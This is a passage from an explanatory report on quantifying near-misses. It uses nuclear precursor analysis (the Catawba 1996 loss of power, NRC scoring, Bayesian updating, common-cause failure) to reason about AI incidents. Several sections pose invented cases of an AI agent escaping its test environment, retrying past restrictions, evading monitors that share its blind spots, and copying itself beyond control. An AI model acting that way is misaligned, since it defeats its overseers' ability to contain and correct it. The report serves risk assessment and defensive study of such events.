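# How close did an AI near-miss come to catastrophe? Separating how often hazards start from how often safeguards fail

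## What a near-miss is evidence of

A near-miss is an event in which a dangerous sequence started, or could have started, and the worst outcome did not follow. One example is an airliner that lines up to land on an occupied taxiway and climbs away in time. Another is a pharmacist spotting the wrong drug in a bag before it leaves the counter. Safety engineers study such events because catastrophes are mostly too rare to count. A fleet of reactors can run for decades without a core melting, but some of its pumps and power lines fail every year, and engineers can use those smaller failures to estimate how likely a meltdown is.

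Nuclear regulators have the longest experience of quantifying near-misses. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) traces the practice to a review committee that in 1978 urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse potentially serious events as they occurred. The NRC set up a programme to do so in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its analysts ask how likely each event was to lead to core damage. People now ask the same kind of question about AI systems, for instance when a model gets out of its test environment and does no lasting harm. The answer depends on two pieces of evidence that every near-miss provides, that a dangerous sequence can start and that something stopped it this time.

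### Catawba, 6 February 1996

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-04, Supplement 1* (1996) describes a loss of grid power at Unit 2 of the Catawba nuclear station in South Carolina. The unit was running at full power early one afternoon when two insulating fittings in its electrical ducts shorted to ground. The short shut down the generator, turbine and reactor, and cut both circuits that supplied the unit with power from the grid. A reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down, and that heat must be removed. The main coolant pumps had lost power, so water circulated through the core by natural convection while smaller pumps fed the steam generators and relief valves vented the steam to the air.

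Catawba 2 had two emergency diesel generators for a loss of grid power, each feeding its own set of safety equipment. Generator 2A started and took up its load. Generator 2B was out of service because staff were working on its battery charger, but they had it back within three hours. According to a chronology that the NRC's regional administrator sent to headquarters (Ebneter, 1996, in *Supporting Documents for the Catawba Loss of Offsite Power Event*), 2B was running by 3:15 pm, and at 6 pm Unit 2 was electrically linked to Unit 1, which had stayed at full power throughout. This let the operators shut down both diesels, one after the other. Grid power came back through a repaired transformer at 1:18 am on 8 February, nearly 37 hours after the fault.

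The core was not damaged, but the reactor cooled faster than it should have. This triggered an emergency injection of water, which filled the cooling system completely. Pressure relief valves then opened about 74 times in a little over six hours, and some reactor coolant ended up on the floor of the containment building.

Safety analysts call the loss of grid power the *initiating event*, which starts a sequence that ends in catastrophe unless something stops it. The diesel generators and the link to Unit 1 were *safeguards*, which can stop a sequence once it has started. Much of the safety literature calls them barriers. The loss of grid power also placed a *demand* on the generators. A demand is an occasion when a safeguard is needed and either holds or fails. One initiating event can produce many demands. Each of those 74 openings was also a demand on a valve to close again, and such valves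 sometimes stick. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists a 1986 case at the Turkey Point 3 reactor in which one opened and failed to close. The *end state* is the outcome whose probability the analyst wants to estimate, which for reactors is core damage.

An *event tree* puts these parts in order. It starts from the initiating event and branches at each safeguard into held or failed. A much simplified tree for Catawba looks like this:

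```
Loss of grid power
|
+-- Generator 2A runs until other power arrives --> core stays cool
|                                                   (what happened)
+-- Generator 2A fails
    |
    +-- Staff restore generator 2B in time -------> core stays cool
    |
    +-- 2B stays out
        |
        +-- Unit 1 supplies power in time --------> core stays cool
        |
        +-- The link comes too late
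            |
            +-- Safe shutdown facility works -----> core stays cool
            |
            +-- Safe shutdown facility fails -----> CORE DAMAGE
```

The safe shutdown facility is a separate installation that staff can use to keep the reactor safe when normal systems are lost, and the Catawba crew manned it that day. The NRC's models have many more branches, including ones for the feedwater pumps and relief valves, but the NRC found that most of the danger came from the paths in which both generators were out, roughly as in the small tree.

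Only the bottom path reaches the end state. The *conditional catastrophe probability* is the probability of reaching that state, given the initiating event and the observed safeguard failures. The rest of this report uses it to measure closeness. The NRC estimated it at about 2 in 1,000 for Catawba. *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (Callan, 1997) reported this as the highest for any event of 1996.

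### Two factors in one product

The tree also shows how to get from single events to long-run risk. For one type of initiating event:

**catastrophe frequency = initiating-event frequency × probability that all safeguards fail**

The first factor is the rate of initiating events per unit of *exposure*, the amount of operation over which they were counted, such as a reactor-year. The second is the probability that a safeguard fails on demand, meaning when it is called on. Sattison describes how the NRC's first analysts estimated the two separately. They took the frequencies of initiating events from the operating experience of US plants between 1969 and 1979. They based the failure probabilities on the failures observed and an estimate of how many times tests and real events had called on the equipment. To get a plant's total risk, an analyst repeats the calculation for each type of initiating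 event and adds up the results.

Two invented hazards show why the separation matters. Suppose that 100 plants each face both of them.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per plant | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 a year |
| Chance that all safeguards fail | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Catastrophes per plant | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Near-misses across 100 plants | about 1 in 11 years | about 100 a year |

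Both hazards have the same expected rate of catastrophe, but a regulator who only counted near-misses would spend all its time on hazard B. Each near-miss of type A had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, a thousand times the chance for type B. Two decades without an incident would be very little evidence about the risk from A.

A tenfold cut in either factor reduces the risk equally, but which factor is easier to cut depends on the hazard. Hazard A has little protection, so adding a second safeguard that fails one time in ten would cut the risk tenfold. Its starting event already happens only once in a thousand years, which makes it hard to study or make rarer. Hazard B starts a hundred times a year, which gives engineers many cases from which to learn why. Its safeguards already fail only once in 10,000 times, and the remaining failures are likely to be ones that disable several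 layers at once, so another layer may help less than its designers expect.

That last problem is part of the second factor. With two safeguards, the probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has*. Suppose each of two generators fails on 1 demand in 50. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 2,500. If half of each generator's failures come from one shared source, such as a bad delivery of fuel, both fail on about 1 demand in 100, which is 25 times as often. Engineers call failures from a shared source *common-cause failures*.

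The Catawba event began with a common-cause failure, in which two shorts in a single episode took out both of the unit's separate circuits to the grid. The NRC traced both shorts to a degraded fitting exposed to moisture and dirt. A broken thermostat had left heaters off in one part of the duct, and the first short helped cause the second by raising the voltage elsewhere.

### "It nearly happened" and "the system worked"

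People tend to sum up a near-miss in one of two ways, and each drops a factor.

A near-miss shows that a dangerous sequence started, but how close it came to catastrophe depends on which safeguards were still available. At Catawba, generator 2A was carrying its load, a second generator was hours from repair, and the reactor next door could share its power. The NRC pointed out that the same event could have been considerably more dangerous at a plant with neither such a link nor a comparable shutdown facility. People who say that a catastrophe nearly happened overlook these remaining safeguards, which did nothing visible on the day, so how dramatic an event looked is a poor guide to how close it came.

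People who say that the system worked are relying on the fact that the sequence stopped. In December 1993, another reactor run by Duke Power Company, Catawba's NRC-licensed operator, also lost grid power and cooled too fast. Emergency injection started at that reactor, McGuire 2, after seven and a half minutes. Duke reported that the plant's overall response had been satisfactory from a safety point of view, which was a fair description of how the event ended. Duke also found the main reason for the rapid cooling, drain valves that stayed open when the power failed, and changed the valves at McGuire. It had not yet changed them at Catawba when Catawba 2 cooled in much the same way just over two years later, and emergency injection followed after about eight minutes.

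There had been warnings about the initiating event as well. Fittings of the same kind had failed at McGuire and at two other US stations, and Duke's maintenance tests at Catawba had found degraded insulators and moisture. A good outcome would not lead anyone to look at those warnings. After the event Duke replaced all the fittings on Unit 2, which affects the first factor, how often the hazard starts. A change to the drain valves affects the second, how often safeguards fail, by giving operators more time.

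A single case in which "the system worked" is also weak statistical evidence that the system is reliable. A generator that fails one time in ten still starts the other nine, so one successful start does little to distinguish a bad generator from an excellent one. Under probability theory, a single event should change our estimates of how often hazards start and how often safeguards fail by quite different amounts.

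### Held, failed, absent, never called upon

Saying "the system worked" after a near-miss is misleading partly because it treats the safeguards as a single unit. A near-miss usually involves several safeguards, and it gives different evidence about each, depending on which of four states that safeguard was in.

Generator 2A *held*, which counts as one success in one demand. A safeguard that was in place but did not work when called upon *failed*, which counts as one failure in one demand. At Turkey Point 3 in 1986, for example, two bad solder joints kept the control rods from inserting automatically, and the operators had to trip the reactor by hand.

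Generator 2B was *absent* because staff had taken it out of service for repair beforehand, so the event didn't test whether it would start. Its absence is evidence of how much of the year a generator spends under repair, which is a different number from how often it fails when needed. If the grid had stayed up that afternoon, the same repair would have been a *degraded condition*, a period in which a safeguard is missing or weakened whether or not an initiating event occurs.

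It can be hard to tell whether a safeguard failed or was absent, and the NRC's documents on Catawba disagree about generator 2B. The information notice describes it as out for unplanned maintenance and Ebneter describes the maintenance as scheduled, while an NRC special inspection lists a "valid failure" of the generator. The 2024 summary reports that an output breaker failed to close, which does not fit the accounts written in 1996. The difference hardly mattered to the plant that day, since one set of safety equipment had no power either way. It does matter for predicting the next event. If generators fail on demand, the remedy is better generators, but if they are too often out for maintenance, the remedy is a different repair schedule.

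Some safeguards were never called upon, so the near-miss gives no evidence of their reliability. The Catawba staff, for example, arranged for an extra skid-mounted diesel generator that could be brought to the site if needed, then dropped the idea. Analysts have to give such a safeguard a failure probability taken from elsewhere, usually from tests. The most common mistake is to credit it with a success because nothing went wrong. An NRC example shows how misleading this can be. A reactor trips, everything that is needed works, and one of the backup cooling systems is never called upon. Twenty days later that system fails a routine test, and it turns out that it would not have worked on the day of the trip.

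### What counts as a near-miss for AI

*Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published in 2024 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, provides the most widely used official vocabulary for AI. It defines an *AI incident* as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly injures people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or certain legal protections, or harms property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

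Neither term is quite the same as near-miss. Most near-misses would be hazards in the OECD's sense, since the harm did not happen. But the OECD's hazards also include standing circumstances, such as a laboratory leaving the passwords to its most capable model on an unprotected server, which is a degraded condition. An event that did some harm is an incident, but it can also be a near-miss for something much worse. And "could plausibly" has no number attached, so an event with a one-in-three chance of disaster and one with a one-in-a-million chance can both be hazards. The label means that harm was possible, but it doesn't indicate how likely the harm was.

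The terms used for reactor incidents fit the following invented case fairly well. During a test, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) looks for a way onto the open internet, finds one, and reaches another company's server. An automatic monitor raises an alarm and an engineer ends the run. The agent's attempt is the initiating event. The network restriction failed, while the monitor and the engineer's intervention worked. If the testers had switched off a limit on the agent's permissions for the experiment, that safeguard was absent. The other company's defences may never have come into play.

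Nobody can say how close this event came without specifying the outcome they have in mind. Even reactors have this problem in a mild form. Sattison notes that at US commercial reactors, a release of radioactive material to the public is less likely than core damage, because the containment building stands in the way. For the escaped agent, the possible outcomes differ much more in how close they were. Damage to the other company's records might have been minutes away. To copy itself elsewhere and keep running beyond anyone's control, the agent would have had to get past several more obstacles. A disaster with thousands of deaths would have required a long chain of further events, most of which nobody has modelled. Two analysts who agree on every fact of the case could therefore estimate the probability at one in five and one in a million, because they are considering different outcomes.

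Reactor analysts can compare events because they use a common end state, core damage. AI has no agreed end state, so anyone estimating how close an event came to catastrophe first has to write one down that a third party could check, specifying the type of harm, its scale, and how soon after the event it would occur.

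## How one near-miss changes two estimates

Once the end state is defined, the analyst can estimate how much one near-miss should change the risk of reaching it. The near-miss adds one observation about how often dangerous sequences start and a separate observation about each safeguard that had to act. Bayes' rule, which gives the formula for updating a probability with new data, determines how much each observation should change the estimates.

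Stan Kaplan wrote about near-misses in risk assessment in 1990, as did Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh. In *Statistical Methods for the Use of Accident Precursor Data* (1993), Bier addressed how to estimate the frequency of rare events from precursor data. In *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (1995), Bier and Yi used simulation to compare several proposed estimators, and argued that near-misses can help most where there are few actual accidents to count.

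### Why counting is not enough

An invented fuel depot can illustrate the arithmetic. A pipeline fills a tank, and occasionally the tank's gauge sticks and the fuel keeps rising past the safe level. This is the initiating event. An automatic switch should then close the inlet. If the switch fails, a separate alarm should prompt an operator to close the inlet by hand. If the alarm fails too, the tank overflows. We assume that an overflow always causes a major fire, which is the end state.

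If the gauge sticks once in a year and the switch closes the inlet, counting alone gives a sticking frequency of one a year, a switch failure probability of zero out of one, and therefore a fire frequency of zero. In *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*, Quigley, Bedford and Walls make the general complaint that the standard estimate of an event rate, the value that makes the observed data most probable, is overly optimistic because it is zero whenever nothing has happened yet. If the switch had failed, the same method would have given it a failure probability of 100%.

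The Bayesian analyst starts instead from a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values of the unknown number are plausible before the event. For the frequency, the usual choice is a gamma distribution. Gamma(a, b) has a mean of a ÷ b, and it works as though someone had already seen a events in b years. If n more events occur in t more years, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is

**Gamma(a + n, b + t), with mean (a + n) ÷ (b + t)**

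The usual choice for a safeguard's failure probability is a beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) and works like a record of *a* failures and *b* successes. After *f* more failures and *s* more successes, it becomes Beta(*a* + *f*, *b* + *s*).

The updates need only addition because each prior has the same algebraic form as the likelihood of the data. The gamma prior for a frequency λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). If events arrive at random at a constant rate, the probability of seeing n of them in t years is proportional to λ^n × e^(−λt). Multiplying the two, as Bayes' rule requires, gives another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + t in place of b. A beta prior updates the same way, by adding the counts of successes and failures to its two parameters.

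An analyst can estimate the frequency and the failure probabilities separately for a similar reason. The probability of the depot's record is the probability that the gauge stuck that many times, multiplied by the probabilities of what the switch did and what the alarm did. Each unknown appears in only one of those terms. So if the analyst's prior opinions about the gauge, the switch and the alarm are also independent, the analyst can update each one on its own evidence. That independence is a strong condition, and it often looks doubtful for AI systems.

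### One stuck gauge

Before the event, the analyst expects the gauge to stick 0.5 times a year and gives both the switch and the alarm a Beta(1, 9) prior, which has a mean failure probability of 0.1. The expected frequency of fires is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0050 a year, or one in 200 years. Two depots can have these same estimates but very different amounts of evidence about their gauges. One might have only a guess at the frequency, Gamma(0.5, 1), which carries the weight of one year of records, while the other has a century of records, Gamma(50, 100).

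| Expected fires per year | Frequency poorly known, Gamma(0.5, 1) | Frequency well known, Gamma(50, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the year starts | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| No stuck gauge all year | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| Gauge sticks once, switch holds | 0.0068 | 0.0046 |
| Gauge sticks once, switch fails, alarm holds | 0.0124 | 0.0083 |

When the gauge sticks once and the switch holds, the estimate rises at the poorly documented depot and falls at the well-documented one. The stuck gauge raises the estimated frequency of sticking from 0.5 to 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 at the first depot, a rise of 50%, and from 0.5 to 51 ÷ 101, or about 0.505, at the second, a rise of 1%. Because the switch held, its estimated failure probability falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11 at both depots, a cut of 9%. The alarm was not needed, so its failure probability stays at 0.1. The 9% cut outweighs the 1% rise but not the 50% rise.

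With nine years of prior experience, the near-miss leaves the total unchanged. Starting from Gamma(4.5, 9), the stuck gauge raises the frequency to 5.5 ÷ 10 = 0.55, and the switch's success lowers its estimated failure probability by an eleventh, so the total is 0.0050 again. A near-miss of this kind raises the total if the analyst has less experience than this and lowers it if the analyst has more. The more experienced analyst already knew that gauges stick and has now found out something about the switch.

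The figure in the last row of the table rises at both depots. The switch's failure raises its estimated failure probability from 0.1 to 2 in 11, or 0.18, while the alarm's success lowers its estimate from 0.1 to 0.09. One failure moves the estimate nine times as far as one success does, because the prior already made success nine times as likely as failure.

A single failure changes the estimate less when the switch has been tested more. If the switch's prior were Beta(10, 90), equivalent to a hundred tests with the same failure rate, one failure would raise the estimated probability of failure only from 0.1 to 11/101, or about 0.109. Two analysts who agree that a safeguard fails one time in ten can therefore revise their estimates by quite different amounts after seeing it fail, without either making a mistake.

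Measuring how close the event itself came to a fire requires a separate calculation, in which the analyst treats the stuck gauge as given and estimates only the chance that the safeguards fail. The NRC's conditional core damage probability (CCDP) does this for reactors.

### What real frequencies look like

Reactor analysts work with priors of both kinds. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, built risk models that can represent most reactors of the common water-cooled designs, and they list the frequency distributions, mostly from US data. Loss of grid power has a Gamma(54.5, 1750) distribution, averaging about one event in 32 reactor-years. A small leak of coolant from the main reactor circuit has a Gamma(0.4, 535) distribution for pressurised-water reactors like Catawba, averaging about one in 1,300 reactor-years. A large pipe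 break has a Gamma(0.3, 50800) distribution, averaging about one in 170,000.

One more loss of grid power, in one more reactor-year, would raise the estimated frequency of such losses by less than 2%. One small leak would multiply the estimated frequency of small leaks by three and a half, and one large break would multiply that of large breaks by more than four. The loss of grid power at Catawba therefore added almost nothing to what the NRC knew about how often US plants lose the grid. The useful evidence was about the fittings and how the plant behaved after the loss of power.

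Those comparisons credit each event with one reactor-year of exposure, which overstates the event's effect, because the analyst probably looked at that reactor-year only after something happened in it. If 100 reactors ran that year and only one had a small leak, the update should add 100 reactor-years, and the estimate rises a little less than threefold. The choice of exposure matters far more where the prior is weak. Suppose ten depots with the same type of gauge run for a year, and a single gauge sticks. Starting from Gamma(0.5, 1), the estimated frequency falls by nearly three-quarters, from 0.5 to 1.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.14 per depot-year. A near-miss report that omits the exposure gives the analyst n but not t, so the estimate could move in either direction.

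For safeguards there is often no such record, so the analyst has to rely on judgement. Ayoub and colleagues used uniform distributions spanning a factor of ten where they had no further information. For example, they put the probability that operators fail to restore a broken emergency diesel generator anywhere between 0.08 and 0.8. Other statisticians get the prior from a group of related systems. Quigley and colleagues do this for railways using empirical Bayes, in which the spread of rates across many types of event supplies the prior for each one. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) also puts a distribution on the prior's parameters, so that near-misses inform those as well. Its example is the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and its abstract reports more consistent results than the conventional Bayesian method.

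### Updating only what the event tested

An event can add different amounts of evidence to different parts of the tree. The loss of power at Catawba added one event to the data on how often such losses happen, one success to generator 2A's record and about 74 demands to the relief valves' record. If generator 2B was out for maintenance, it affects only the estimate of time out of service, which has its own beta distribution.

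Crediting a safeguard that never acted makes an accident look less likely than it is, as the alarm at the depot shows. Suppose the gauge sticks 20 times over the years and the switch closes the inlet each time. The switch's estimated failure probability falls to 1 in 30. The alarm has still not been needed, so its estimate stays at 1 in 10, and the chance that both fail is 1 in 300. An analyst who counts 20 successes for "the safety system" and applies them to both safeguards would get 1 in 900, which is three times too low. The error grows with every near-miss the switch stops, so it is likely to be largest at the sites with the best-looking records.

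Accident investigators sometimes find that the tree itself was wrong. *Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures*, from the Idaho National Laboratory, notes that people looking back after a major accident can often find earlier events that signalled it. Such an event may have pointed to a cause that nobody had recognised, or to a known cause that was more likely than people thought. The gamma and beta updates can account for a known cause that is more likely than expected, but they can't give an unrecognised cause any probability until someone adds a branch for it.

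### When the safeguards fail together

The table assumed that the switch and the alarm fail independently. Suppose instead that one team maintains both. With probability 0.1 the team neglects them, and each then fails 0.9 of the time. Otherwise, each fails 0.011 of the time. Each still fails about 0.1 of the time overall, so separate records of the switch and the alarm would look the same as before.

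The probability that both safeguards fail is now about 0.081, up from 0.01 when they were independent. Almost all of it comes from the neglected case (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9). Before anything has happened, the expected frequency of fires is 0.041 a year instead of 0.0050.

Now the gauge sticks and the switch fails. A neglected switch fails far more often than a sound one, so the probability of neglect rises from 0.1 to 0.90. The alarm's failure probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.81 before the alarm is even tested, whereas in the independent case it would have stayed at 0.1. Then the alarm works and the operator closes the inlet. A sound alarm is more likely to work than a neglected one, so the probability of neglect drops to 0.48. Because the switch failed, though, the alarm's failure probability for the next occasion is still about 0.44.

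Although the alarm worked the only time it was needed, the analyst should now think it more than four times as likely to fail as before. If the gauge's frequency was poorly known, the expected frequency of fires is now 0.29 a year, seven times its starting value. If the gauge's frequency was well known, it is 0.20 a year.

The rule that a near-miss gives no evidence about a safeguard it never called on also assumes that safeguards fail independently. If the gauge sticks and the switch holds, the probability of neglect falls to 0.011 and the alarm's failure probability to 0.02, even though the alarm was never called on. This large drop after one success comes from the crude assumption that a neglected switch almost never works. If neglected switches failed only half the time, one success would lower the probability of neglect from 0.1 to 0.053.

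The effect of a safeguard failure on the estimates is less sensitive to the assumptions. Even if an analyst had given shared neglect only a one-in-a-thousand chance, one failure of the switch would raise their estimate of the alarm's failure probability from 0.012 to 0.078, more than sixfold. A small prior suspicion of a shared weakness is enough to make the first failure the most informative part of the near-miss.

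### The beta factor

Reactor analysts put common-cause failures into their models with a number called the *beta factor*, which has nothing to do with the beta distribution. It is the share of a component's failures that also take out its partner. If each of two generators fails with probability Q, and β is the beta factor, then

**probability that both fail ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²**

The left-hand term is the chance of a shared failure, and the squared term is the chance that two separate failures coincide. Ayoub and colleagues let β range from 2% to 20% for parallel parts of a single system. For the earlier pair of generators, each failing on 1 demand in 50, a β of 2% raises the chance of a double failure from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 1,300, and a β of 20% raises it to about 1 in 235. At 20%, shared failures account for over nine-tenths of double failures, and a more reliable generator helps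 only to the extent that it also removes shared causes.

Analysts first group components that have the same manufacturer, maintenance, environment or purpose. The beta factor is crude for groups of three or more, because it assumes that a shared failure disables the whole group. Other methods assign separate shares to failures of two components, three components and so on.

Deficits in safety culture, organisation, design and procedures can weaken safeguards across a whole plant, but risk models typically leave them out. Ayoub and colleagues add a second layer to account for them. From their database of nuclear events, they judged that the beta factor between systems was 10 to 100 times smaller than within one system, and used a range of 0.02% to 2%. Even these small values make joint failure more likely. A typical safety system fails about once in 10,000 demands, so two independent systems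 would fail together about once in 100 million. Plant-wide causes alone would make both fail between 2 times in 100 million and 2 times in a million, which is 2 to 200 times the independent rate.

Evidence for these numbers tends to come from near-misses because they call on several safeguards at once, whereas a routine test of one pump at a time can't show how failures are linked. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis*, from 1998, starts from the premise that precursor data are a rich source of information on dependencies between systems. The NRC's first analysts picked out any event with two or more failures for a closer look, according to Sattison, and attributed part of the lower risk they found in 1980–81 to looser coupling between the failures in that period's precursors.

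When one generator fails and its twin was never called on to run, the analyst has to decide whether the twin might have shared the fault. With Q at 0.02 and a beta factor of 10%, one generator's failure raises the other's probability of failing to about 0.12. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues, 2018) explains the reasoning behind the NRC's approach when it grades how much a lapse at a plant mattered for safety. The NRC and the industry have since continued to discuss which assumptions are right.

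The beta factor and the neglected depot describe different sorts of shared cause. A batch of bad fuel is temporary, and once the twin has started, the analyst knows that this batch did not stop it. A design flaw or a careless team persists, which is why the alarm still looked unreliable after it had worked. A fixed beta factor suits temporary causes such as bad fuel. For lasting causes, the analyst has to use the near-miss to update the probability of the flaw itself. Bier and Yi proposed a Bayesian method for dependencies in a second 1995 paper, *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data*.

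### When one cause starts the sequence and defeats the safeguards

All of these examples kept the frequency of stuck gauges separate from the reliability of the safeguards. This is fairly safe for a fuel depot, since a stuck gauge has little to do with whether the switch works, but reactors have exceptions. Service water carries heat away from a plant's equipment, including equipment that would respond to an emergency, so losing it can start a dangerous sequence and weaken the response to it. Ayoub and colleagues treat a total loss of service water as an initiating event, expected about once in 4,000 reactor-years. It has its own event tree, in which the analyst can mark the systems that depend on service water as failed.

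The problem is harder to contain with AI systems. A stuck gauge doesn't affect what the switch does next, but when an AI agent tries to get out of its test environment, the agent itself causes the initiating event, and whatever led to the attempt may also affect whether the safeguards can stop it. An agent that keeps working at a task after a restriction blocks it is more likely to start such a sequence, and more likely to look for a way round the next restriction. Skill at finding software flaws helps it get past the first barrier and the ones behind it. If the monitor runs on a copy of the same model, the two may also share blind spots, which would be a second common cause of safeguard failure.

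Some invented numbers show the size of the mistake this can lead to. One model in ten has a property of this sort.

| | Models with the property | Models without it | Average over all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of models | 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 | |
| Initiating events a year | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that all safeguards fail | 0.082 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Catastrophes a year | 0.262 | 0.0004 | 0.027 |

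Multiplying the two averages gives 0.5 × 0.010 = 0.0050 a year, the depot's old figure. The correct average is 0.027, more than five times as high. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance makes up about four-fifths of the risk.

The formula from the start of the report, frequency multiplied by the probability that all safeguards fail, still holds, but the failure probability has to be the one that applies when an initiating event has happened. In this example, 64% of initiating events come from the one model in ten with the property, so the chance that all safeguards fail is 0.053 averaged over events but 0.010 averaged over models. A developer who checked the safeguards on a representative sample of models would get the lower number and wrongly use it in the formula.

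The effect of a near-miss changes too. Suppose the safeguards stopped an initiating event picked at random. With separate estimates, the event would not change the safeguards' estimated failure probability, and their success would lower it slightly. Here the event itself is evidence about the model. Learning that the model started a sequence raises the probability that it has the property from 0.10 to 0.64, and learning that the safeguards held lowers it only to 0.62. The chance that all the safeguards fail next time therefore rises from 0.010 to 0.052, even though none of them failed this time.

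The dependence can also run the other way. A clumsy model may run into restrictions often but rarely get past them, while a more capable model seldom runs into them but often gets past them when it does. Suppose that nine models in ten are clumsy, with 0.55 initiating events a year and a 0.002 chance that all safeguards fail, and that the capable one has 0.05 events a year and a 0.082 chance. The averages are again 0.5 and 0.010, and multiplying them gives 0.0050 catastrophes a year, but the true expected rate is about 0.0014. Clumsy models then cause almost all the near-misses. If a developer replaced them all with the capable kind, near-misses would fall by about 90%, while the expected rate of catastrophe would rise about threefold, from 0.0014 to 0.0041.

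Analysts can handle part of this problem as they do with service water, by splitting initiating events by cause and giving each cause its own tree. A tester who leaves a network connection open by mistake and an agent that searches for one belong in different trees, even if both end with the agent on the internet. In the worked example, ordinary multiplication gives the right answer when the two sorts of model have separate columns. But to make the split, someone has to find out why the agent made the attempt, and a record showing only that it reached an outside server isn't enough to determine that.

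Staged demands are an imperfect substitute for real ones. The copulas paper makes this point about reactor equipment: a safety system's failure probability in normal conditions will generally differ from its failure probability in an accident, because the accident itself affects the system. The two are still correlated, since the same components are involved, so a good test record should raise confidence in the accident figure, but by less than the same number of successes in real accidents would. Copulas can model this correlation by joining two separate distributions into one without changing either, and the analyst chooses how strongly to tie them. For an AI monitor, the number that matters most is how strongly to tie its failure probability in staged escapes to its failure probability in genuine ones, and staged escapes alone cannot supply that number.

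An agent blocked by a restriction may try again, whereas the sequence at the depot ends once the switch closes the inlet. One initiating event can therefore produce many demands on the restriction. If a restriction fails on one attempt in a hundred, independently each time, an agent that makes 50 attempts gets through about 40% of the time. The failure probability per initiating event then depends on the agent's persistence, which is also a property of the model and may be correlated with how often it starts sequences.

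Copies of an AI model have the same weights (the numbers fixed in training), whereas two pumps of the same make differ a little in wear and age. A disposition found in one copy is therefore present in all of them. A thousand runs of one model provide a lot of evidence about how often that model starts a hazard, but they are close to a single observation of how common the disposition is among models. A new model may have different dispositions, so a prior taken from its predecessor should be wide enough to allow for that.

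## How the US nuclear regulator scores a near-miss

Analysts in the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme score how close a single event came to core damage, which updating the estimates of long-run risk does not show. They enter what went wrong into a computer model of the plant and calculate how likely core damage was from that point. The arithmetic is short, and the hard part is deciding which facts about the day to enter.

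### From event report to risk model

US nuclear plants must report certain events to the NRC. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 165 reports for 2024. Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, screen the reports and keep any event that meets at least one criterion on the NRC's list. The list includes reactor shutdowns with complications, such as control rods that fail to insert, as well as losses of grid power, coolant leaks and failures of safety equipment. They also keep any event that the company running the plant scored at one in a million or higher, and any other that in their experience could have led to core damage. They kept 24 of the 165 reports.

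An NRC analyst then reviews the remaining reports, and often a rough calculation is enough. At Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland, a fault had disabled a diesel generator for nine days, within the 14 that the plant's operating rules allow. The analyst ruled the event out for that reason but still ran the model, which gave one in ten million. Sixteen of the 24 reports fell below the threshold. The other eight yielded nine precursors, because one report covered both reactors at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania.

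A tenth precursor came from an inspection at Waterford in Louisiana, where a diesel generator had failed a 24-hour test and the company had issued no event report. Plants typically don't report the failure of one train (a complete set of equipment) in a system that has several, so a programme that relied on event reports alone would miss some degraded conditions. The NRC finds some of these by also reading inspection reports and asking its regional analysts.

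A full analysis uses the NRC's own risk model of the plant, which contains the event trees and an ordinary failure probability for each component and operator action. The analyst corrects any errors in how the model represents the plant and marks what failed. The analyst first calculates a score assuming the crew repairs nothing, then adds recovery actions, which are ways staff could have restored a lost function.

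A company that wants credit for a recovery action has to show that the equipment was in place at the time, and that the crew had written procedures, training and enough time to use it. It also has to consider whether using the equipment would have kept the crew from repairing something else. The extra diesel that Catawba's staff arranged and then dropped would earn no credit under this guidance.

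After that, the analyst reruns the model with the most doubtful assumptions changed. A second analyst and the branch chief check every evaluation. Evaluations of precursors also go to division managers and to the company, which has 30 days to comment. Before 2024, the NRC sent a company the draft evaluation only if the score was one in 10,000 or more.

### Scoring an initiating event

If the reactor tripped (shut down automatically or in an emergency), the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), using a fixed pattern for the model's settings.

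| What the analyst knows | Setting in the model |
|---|---|
| This initiating event happened | Probability 1 |
| Other initiating events did not | Probability 0 |
| A safeguard failed or was out of service | Failed |
| A safeguard worked | Its ordinary failure probability |
| Nothing called on a safeguard | Its ordinary failure probability, or failed if a later test shows that it was broken that day |

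Suppose that a reactor loses grid power while one of its two generators is under repair. The other generator starts and runs. Generators fail on 1 demand in 50, and the chance that everything behind them also fails is 1 in 10. The score is

**CCDP = 1 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002**

The first 1 stands for the loss of power and the second for the generator under repair. The invented numbers give 2 in 1,000, which is also the NRC's score for Catawba 2, where generator 2A ran and 2B was under repair. The NRC's model treats the two generators in the same way.

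As the table shows, the NRC takes the failures that occurred as given but still counts the chance that the working safeguards would have failed. Generator 2A did start, for example, but the score includes the probability that it would not have. If analysts treated such successes as certain, every near-miss would score zero, because in each one something stopped the sequence.

### The choice of what to hold fixed

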